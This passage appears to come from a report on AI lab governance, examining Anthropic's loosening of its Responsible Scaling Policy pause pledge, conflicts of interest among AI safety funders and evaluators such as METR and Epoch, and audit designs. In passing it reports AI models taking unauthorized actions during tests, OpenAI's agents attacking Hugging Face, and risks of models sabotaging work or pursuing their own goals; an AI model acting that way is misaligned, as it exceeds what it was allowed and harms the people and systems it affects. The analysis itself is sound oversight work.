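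OpenAI's mission probably made compromise harder in 2023. Directors of an ordinary company would have had little reason to consider letting it collapse, and its executives could hardly have claimed that humanity needed the company to stay in business.

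## Did Anthropic rationalize its change of course or learn from evidence?

Anthropic's biggest change of course is easier to trace than the disputes at OpenAI, which depend heavily on private records. Anthropic published its original promise, the policy that replaced it and its reasons for the change. It is much harder to tell whether the company changed its mind because of what it had learned or because the promise had become inconvenient.

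### How Anthropic reached the frontier

Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, describes three stages in Anthropic's position. At first, the company wasn't sure whether it should work on making AI more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to believe it should push for progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

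Anthropic's public record fits this outline. The company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude in March 2023, explaining in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later it announced that Claude 3 Opus beat its rivals on most common tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of developments by October 2026: $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and Claude taking the lead on 26% of AI development tasks.

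The early caution may not have been very strong, since several of Anthropic's founders had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3. People also disagree about whether the second stage involved a promise. Some of the argument took place in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's main safety policy. One critic recalled asking Anthropic employees about an apparent promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and many denied that the company had broken one. Another commenter said that early investors had believed Dario Amodei when he told them Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier. Without a written record of those conversations, outsiders can't tell whether he made a promise or described a plan.

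### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a better test, because its wording is public. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet the safeguards for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

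In a footnote, Anthropic rejected an argument much like the one it later adopted, writing that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The footnote was about how to classify a model's danger, which determined whether Anthropic had to pause. The only exception to pausing was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic would use it only after consulting governments.

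In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, again in a footnote. It could now lower its safeguards if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act. Yet the opening summary of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

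Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The table shows what Anthropic promised to do, under each version, if it couldn't meet its own safety standard.

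| Situation | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Pause | Delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Rivals are close and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| Rivals are close and at least one lacks strong safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the standard if that rival reaches a danger threshold | No promise to delay |

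The promises in the last column cover only models that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large expert research teams. The last row matters most because it describes the race that Anthropic expects. The final change would seem modest to someone who had read the 2024 footnote but enormous to someone who had read only the opening summary.

Anthropic also changed its starting point. It used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if rivals lacked similar ones, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

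Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards already in place, and it added some duties. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains its reasons for going ahead with its models. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

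### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for changing course was the race argument that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" and said it wanted to prepare for it.

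Everyone involved in 2023 already knew that a company could pause while its rivals kept going, so this reasoning alone can't show that Anthropic learned anything. The change counts as learning only if it rests on something the company knew in 2026 but not in 2023.

Some evidence could plausibly have justified Anthropic's change of course. Governments had shown much less interest in strict regulation than Karnofsky and others had hoped, so a voluntary pause was less likely to lead to rules that bound everyone. Williams and Freund also report Karnofsky saying that even the current safeguards had been hard to put in place. He says that no company can yet protect a model from the most capable governments, which is the highest level of security defined by the research institute RAND. A promise to pause until Anthropic reached that level could have meant pausing for years.

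Anthropic had also learned that the pledge distorted its own judgment. If it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so it had a strong incentive to decide that the model hadn't. This is an unusually frank admission that a safety rule can encourage motivated reasoning. Anthropic removed the penalty, but it could instead have kept it and let outsiders decide when a model crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

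### Zarkesh's explanation

Zarkesh's November 2026 letter to former colleagues is the fullest insider account of how sincere people could end up rationalizing. If Anthropic is the company most likely to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead. A safety measure that might make it fall behind then looks dangerous, and the company needs an exceptionally strong reason to adopt it. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong that reason apparently had to be.

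The belief also gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its rivals. If OpenAI turned out to be nearly as careful, Anthropic would find it harder to justify speeding up in the name of safety. Zarkesh thinks individuals feel this too, since people who took the job to help humanity would be less comfortable with their own work if they thought better of competitors.

Zarkesh gives one other example of a safety policy giving way to competition. Anthropic decided to end "zero data retention", an arrangement in which it keeps no record of certain business customers' exchanges with its models, and then reversed the decision. These records can help a company detect misuse, but customers may also have good reasons to want privacy, so this example is less clear than the pause.

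The letter has limits as evidence. Zarkesh arrived in the month when Anthropic first widened the exception for rivals, so the account of the earlier stages is secondhand. The letter doesn't describe a particular meeting where someone used the mission to defeat a safety proposal. People who quit, like people who stay, have a reason to believe they made the right choice.

Distrust of rivals can also be correct even when it is convenient. Several of OpenAI's own former leaders have given testimony that gives reason to worry about Sam Altman's honesty. To show bias, critics would need to find cases where Anthropic dismissed a rival's safety work that it would have praised from its own staff.

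### Other critics

Mrinank Sharma, an AI safety researcher, left Anthropic on February 9, 2026, two weeks before the new policy. In the resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma praises colleagues' kindness and integrity but writes that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma does not allege that anyone broke a rule, and says the same difficulty exists in society at large. The letter mentions two internal documents that explain the concern in more detail, one about transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented their release. A week later, *Fortune* reported that Amodei had also acknowledged the difficulty of balancing safety with profit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

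Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, made the sharper accusation in September that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how high the stakes were, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues still at Anthropic partly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, speaking only for himself, said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

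If Coxon and Hubinger are right, ethical fading is a poor explanation for Anthropic's conduct. Its staff talk about extinction constantly, and Nolan reports that its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who carry on while aware of the danger need a justification, and the race argument provides one. Whether it is a rationalization depends on whether they would accept the same argument if it favored slowing down.

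Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, rejects the premise that it matters who builds superintelligence first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone, no matter who builds it. If so, a careful lab that speeds up to beat a careless one gains nothing and leaves less time to stop them both. That would make Anthropic's strategy disastrous, but not dishonest. Many researchers think the danger depends a good deal on how carefully a company works, and if they are right, it could matter very much who builds it first.

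Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that Anthropic changed much. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that from its first policy the company focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm its products could already do. On that view, Anthropic dropped a "veneer of safety" in 2026 and had less to rationalize than its disappointed supporters think.

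### The case for Anthropic

Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms at length in October 2026. He argued that most of what Calvin disliked followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years, which he calls the "race to the top". The strategy is to raise the standard for everyone by showing that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

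The RSP is good evidence of Anthropic's influence. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and say these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. A small research institute with no competitive product would probably have had much less effect.

However, this example doesn't show that Anthropic has to lead. When it published the first RSP, most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 stronger than Anthropic's models. Anthropic had enough influence from close behind to set a pattern that much of the industry followed. Amodei may have better examples, but this one supports staying near the frontier more than advancing it.

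The defense of the new policy is stronger. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and explained why. Using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. If the company was never going to pause alone, dropping the pledge openly was the most honest choice. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably, partly because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

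Anthropic has also made sacrifices. It supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version. It placed strict limits on what its models will do in biology, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. In early 2026 it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. Zarkesh gives the company "a great deal of credit" for other recent sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run, moving many capabilities researchers to safety work and letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

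### Did Anthropic give its reasons in advance?

A company can announce the same change of course whether it learned from evidence or rationalized, so it helps to look at what came before the announcement. A company that says in advance what would change its mind can less easily invent a reason afterward.

Anthropic passes part of this test. When it announced the first RSP, it called the commitments its "current best guess" and said it would almost certainly have to correct them. Karnofsky had also discussed "escape clauses" in an earlier article, suggesting that a company might stop following its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models. Anthropic made a similar idea part of its policy in the October 2024 footnote, 16 months before version 3.0.

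But the original exception was far narrower, and people at Anthropic seem to have described the policy in much stronger terms. One critic says employees stated more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that there was probably some truth in them, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

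Anthropic let people take jobs and offer support in the belief that its pledge would hold when it became hard to keep, even though it had reserved the right to change the policy and, by late 2024, had published the reason it would later use. This is the weakest part of its record. Correcting that belief in 2024 would have lost Anthropic some admiration but no computing power.

### Did the changes all go one way?

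People who reason well can't predict which way they will next change their minds. If they expect to decide tomorrow that a rule is too strict, they should already think so today. A long run of changes in the convenient direction is therefore a warning sign of rationalization, though a single real trend, such as rivals catching up, can also produce one. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the table sorts the main changes.

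| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals; up to six months between full rounds of tests instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more internal criticism and outside advice |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for AI that could help governments' weapons programs |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
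| February 2026 | No pledge to pause; weaker promises on future security | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap |
| April 2026 | None | The Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |

Anthropic mostly loosened the rules about when it must stop or spend heavily, and mostly tightened the rules about what it must disclose and who may check it. Disclosure is valuable and can lead to pressure from regulators and staff, but it sets back a company in a race much less than stopping does.

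Anthropic loosened some of its rules soon after having trouble meeting them. In 2024 it admitted completing one set of tests three days late, then extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also admitted that some tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for, and dropped the specific figure for the margin. Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily and judged that they posed minimal risk. Still, the shuttle engineers also came to accept more damage by changing a standard after missing it.

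The change with the most suspicious timing came in February 2026. On February 10, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to argue in writing that it had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

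There is an innocent explanation. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, long before that model existed. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though it had concluded the model was below the threshold. Drafts from 2025 could show whether the higher threshold was already planned.

### Did Anthropic accept real costs?

Sacrifices for safety are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about it, but weaker evidence against rationalization, because people who reason in a biased way are usually sincere. Sam Bankman-Fried's colleagues could have pointed to donations, but those would have shown little about how FTX treated its customers' deposits.

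Zarkesh's theory predicts that Anthropic will give up money more readily than its position in the AI race. Refusing the Pentagon's terms and turning away Chinese customers cost it sales, but neither required it to slow its research. Delaying a release also costs sales, but a company can often still use the model internally. These choices are admirable and compatible with the theory.

Delaying a training run and moving researchers away from capabilities are different, because both can delay the next model. They are the best evidence that Anthropic will sometimes risk its lead, and they come from its critic's own letter. But both are recent, and they came in a year when Anthropic's models had taken unauthorized actions during tests, OpenAI was also pausing training, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had called for ways to slow automated AI development. They would be stronger evidence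 if Anthropic had made these sacrifices while its main rival was speeding up. Mowshowitz doesn't think Amodei's examples were cynical, but he believes other legitimate considerations forced the company's decision in several of them.

Anthropic is partly responsible for how much a pause would cost it. In 2023 it promised to keep its finances ready for a pause, and three years later Calvin pointed to its computing deals worth $500 billion. A company with commitments that large will naturally find the case against pausing more persuasive. The deals may have been necessary to compete, but Anthropic's policy doesn't list them as a reason.

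Williams and Freund point out that if only collective action can make AI safe, as Anthropic argues, the company should push for strong rules that bind everyone. Its support for SB 53 is consistent with this. Its leaked draft of a federal bill is less consistent, because the draft would have overridden parts of state law and, according to Calvin, made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

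### Did Anthropic listen to critics first?

People can check whether they are fooling themselves by asking someone who disagrees before the decision is final. Critics had warned years earlier that a company free to rewrite its commitments hasn't really committed to anything. Some defenders of the RSP pointed in reply to its clear conditions for a pause. The critics correctly predicted what would happen, and one person in the discussion under Karnofsky's post acknowledged that a critic's view of such policies had held up better than their own.

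Karnofsky says he received private feedback on drafts of version 3.0, and he published long answers to likely objections on the day it came out. But Anthropic held no public consultation before giving up its best-known promise. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which quotes *Time*. A unanimous vote could mean that the argument was very strong, or that none of the people voting were likely to oppose it. Karnofsky, the policy's chief designer, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so had a large financial interest in the company. His reasoning may still be sound, but that interest makes an independent opponent more valuable.

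Anthropic does better on criticism after the fact. It clarified two passages within six weeks because readers found them unclear, and later in April it gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. Hubinger and Marks publicly endorsed some of Coxon's warnings while holding senior jobs. In Version 3.0, Anthropic also promises that no agreement will stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, though Sharma's unpublished documents show that ordinary confidentiality can still keep an important criticism inside the company.

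Anthropic probably learned that its original pledge was badly designed. The evidence of rationalization is stronger in how slowly it corrected the belief that the pledge was binding, and in its tendency to loosen its restraints rather than slow down.

An agreement among labs to slow frontier development may offer a better test of whether Anthropic is rationalizing. Several labs say they want to slow down together, and OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text and which labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch but allows that OpenAI may favor a measure that suits its own position. Any workable agreement will have flaws that Anthropic's staff can find. They could write down now which flaws would justify refusing, before they know whether joining would mean losing Anthropic's lead.

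## Can funders and evaluators of AI labs judge them independently?

A lab that may be fooling itself can ask outsiders to check its reasoning. But the outsiders who understand frontier AI best often share funders, friends and former employers with the people they judge. This is a conflict of interest because their money, careers or relationships give them a reason to prefer one answer, whether or not they act on it.

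### Anthropic's shares and AI safety's money

Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, were among Anthropic's first investors. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz had also served as a non-voting board observer.

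The size of the stake is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts it at $500 million in 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, so the couple would have owned about 0.8% of it. The same share would have been worth about $12 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, though the new shares Anthropic has issued since March 2025 would reduce that figure. If the unnamed nonprofit pays for AI safety work, the field's budget now depends partly on Anthropic's share price.

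Coefficient's grants are easier to trace. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists about $20 million in cash from Coefficient and Good Ventures in 2025 (MATS's *Financial Transparency*). Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists a $22.7 million grant from October 2026. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is funded by a $36 million grant (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so money from an early investor in Anthropic helped pay for an inquiry into Anthropic's main rival.

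METR has more varied support. It announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026 (METR), and its donors include the Pew and Packard charities. But its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient funded (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round, was the source of a 2025 grant to METR worth $548,000 with matching funds (Longterm Wiki, *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*).

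Donations from Anthropic's staff could soon far exceed all of this. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price, and Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). By comparison, Good Ventures has given away a little over $5 billion in its history, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research in 2024.

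None of this money is certain. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Karnofsky has written that his wife's pledge isn't legally binding. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by late November, which would make the founders' pledge worth about $75 billion. Charities counting on the gifts therefore have a reason to want the share price to recover.

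### Family ties and job moves

Some of these relationships are older than Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the Trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and another of the first five trustees, had stepped down in late 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Ajeya Cotra, who spent years working on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, is on METR's technical staff.

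Each of these moves is innocent on its own. Few people took AI risk seriously in 2017, and they naturally hired, married and funded one another. The problem is that the same small group now includes the people who build the technology, pay for research on its dangers and judge whether the builders are being careful.

### Checking a viral accusation

Kevin Bass (September 2026) posted on social media what he called an audit of the "Anthropic Network" and demanded a congressional investigation. His main claims vary considerably in quality.

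| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | False as stated. METR refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. |
| Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock | Unconfirmed. The amount is plausible, but the couple's spokesman won't say which nonprofit owns the shares. |
| The funders behind AI safety also pay for journalism about AI's dangers | Partly confirmed. Coefficient is the main funder of *Transformer*, a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. |
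| METR can't afford to let Anthropic fail | Unsupported. METR has many donors with no known stake in Anthropic. |

*Transformer* disclosed Coefficient's support in an article about these very conflicts, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Bass thinks the network exaggerates the dangers of AI, while Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Both could be right, because someone can overestimate the risk from AI in general and still trust a friend's company too much. To support these accusations, Bass would need to show that evaluators overstate risks at every lab, and Gyges would need to show that they judge Anthropic more leniently than its rivals.

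### How judgment bends without a bribe

People can favor their own side even when they are paid to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file on a motorcycle accident. One played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Each privately predicted what a judge would award and could win a bonus for a close guess.

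When participants knew their roles before they read the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were $18,555 higher on average than the defendants'. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was $6,936. Knowing their side beforehand seems to have changed how they read the evidence. An evaluator who opens a safety report hoping that the lab is careful may read it with a similar bias.

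Selection can produce bias even if every evaluator is perfectly fair. Suppose that three equally competent evaluators would give different honest estimates of the chance of a serious accident, and that such estimates follow a bell curve around 6% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the lab correctly guesses which evaluator will be the most favorable and invites only that one, the expected estimate is

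6 − (0.85 × 2) ≈ 4.3%,

where 0.85 is how far, in standard deviations, the lowest of three random draws falls below the average. Nobody has lied, and the evaluator may never learn why the lab chose them.

People also select themselves for this work. Someone who thinks no company should build advanced AI may not want a job that involves working closely with labs. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that the organization has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs. They have the right skills, but they are likely to have friends at the labs and may one day want a job there.

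Labs can also influence evaluators by controlling access. METR needs their unreleased models and internal data, and a lab that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. METR stands by the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but acknowledges there that its need for good relations with companies affected its process, including how it handled disputes over redactions and some unflattering claims. This warning is more credible than those in Bass's post because METR had a reason not to publish it.

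Friendships with lab staff can also make evaluators less independent. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with similar ties to an audited firm would often have to withdraw. An evaluator may be reluctant to tell a friend that their safety case is weak, and can easily mistake that reluctance for a charitable reading of the evidence.

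Funders can also be biased in what they decline to support. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But Coefficient might just think protests don't work. Moskovitz also told the *Times* that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier" should slow down, which complicates the accusation. Coefficient has acknowledged its large share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It could answer Elmore better by publishing its reasons for rejecting groups that want to stop AI development.

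### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many of these ties are public because the people involved disclosed them. Karnofsky has said that he often opens meetings by mentioning his marriage. Disclosure is better than secrecy, but one experiment suggests that it can backfire.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked about 150 students to play advisers or guessers. The guessers earned money for accurately estimating the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. The advisers could examine the jars more closely and sent the guessers a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In one of the groups where advisers earned more from high guesses, the guessers knew how their advisers were paid.

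| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the guessers more skeptical, and the gap between the suggestion and the guess grew by $2.67. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the average guess was $1.33 higher than when the conflict was secret. As a result, the advisers earned more and the guessers earned less.

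According to the researchers, advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the skepticism they expected, or they may have felt free to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned. The second explanation is a form of moral licensing, with disclosure as the good deed.

Later experiments limit this result. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure helped when clients could punish biased advisers. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that its harmful effect could disappear when advisers dealt with the same clients repeatedly and could build a reputation. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. But Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure made people trust a conflicted adviser less yet feel more pressure to take the advice, because refusing it would imply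 that the adviser was corrupt.

METR resembles the advisers with a reputation to protect more than the students in the jar experiment. It publishes repeatedly for readers who can compare its judgments with what happens later, so I expect its disclosures to do more good than harm. In a private meeting, though, an official who has just heard a lab employee openly admit a conflict may find it rude to keep doubting the employee's advice. Knowing that a conflict exists also doesn't tell anyone how much to discount the advice. In the experiment, guessers discounted the advice they received by too little to offset the exaggeration.

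### FrontierMath

Epoch AI had a conflict of interest over its FrontierMath benchmark that the people affected didn't know about. The benchmark, introduced in November 2024, is a collection of very hard, unpublished math problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

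Many contributors hadn't known about the funding, and in January 2025 a critic complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had kept it from them. Some people are willing to help measure AI but don't want to help a particular company improve it. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six mathematicians who had made significant contributions told her they hadn't known that OpenAI would have special access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

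Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch then clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a separate set of 50.

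Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that doesn't show cheating, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have given its version more computing power or used a different set of problems. Outsiders had no good way to check, because the safeguards were a verbal promise and an incomplete set of withheld solutions.

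The omission counts as misconduct under the definition used here, because Epoch owed the contributors the truth about who would get their work. Epoch's contract is enough to explain the omission without the mission. A small nonprofit wanted to build an expensive test, and the customer paying for it asked for secrecy. Someone at Epoch could have seen the secrecy requirement as an ordinary confidentiality clause, which would be ethical fading, but Besiroglu's account doesn't show what the staff thought when they signed the contract.

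Epoch promised to be more open with contributors, and it gave OpenAI no access to 20 of the 50 problems in a later, harder set. It still does paid work for AI companies (its funding page gives Google as an example), but it now tells readers about these relationships.

### Which safeguards answer the criticism?

Evaluators and labs have tightened several rules. In March 2026, METR told *Transformer* that it banned donations from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It now bans donations from all frontier lab employees. The wider ban matters more since Anthropic's listing, because thousands of the company's employees will soon be able to give away large sums.

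METR's free use of the labs' models remains a weakness in its independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that relies on millions of dollars' worth of free access doesn't clearly meet that standard. METR's new funding may let it pay for the access it uses in its own research, so that companies would provide free access only for what an evaluation requires.

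Paying the evaluator directly is worse in one way, because the company can hire a different one. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When it announced this arrangement, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, supports that view. But Accenture's staff are less likely than METR's to have lived with the people they are checking, so a lab may learn something from using both.

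Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest steps aside from a decision, works well when few people have conflicts. Matheny could leave the Trust because others could replace him. Recusal works less well if half of an evaluator's staff have close friends at the lab, since the remaining staff may lack the necessary expertise. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

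Giving shares away also solves only part of the problem. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer stand to gain personally, but a nonprofit that keeps the shares can make bigger grants if Anthropic prospers. It could remove most of this incentive by selling them on a schedule fixed in advance. Selling would also make the field less dependent on one company's fortunes, a danger that FTX Future Fund grantees experienced when FTX collapsed. The nonprofit could answer Bass by publishing its name and how much it holds.

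The best evidence of independence is criticism that a captured evaluator would have withheld. METR wrote in May 2026 that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). These serious objections are hard to reconcile with Bass's claim that METR can't risk upsetting Anthropic.

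They don't rule out a milder bias, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. An unbiased evaluator would probably have concluded the same, but so would a friendly one, after criticizing the details. To test for this bias, someone could remove the labs' names from several safety reports, as far as possible, and give the reports to two groups of experts, one with ties to Anthropic and one without. If the first group became noticeably more lenient once it learned which report was Anthropic's, Gyges would have a much stronger case.

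## Which organizational structures reduce misconduct?

An evaluator's sympathies matter less if the lab can't choose, pay or dismiss the evaluator. The best evidence for this comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomized trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

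### Auditors that the client can't choose

Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, only $200 to $300, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

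The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The new system applied to 233 of them, according to 3ie, an organization that helped to fund the research. It changed four things:

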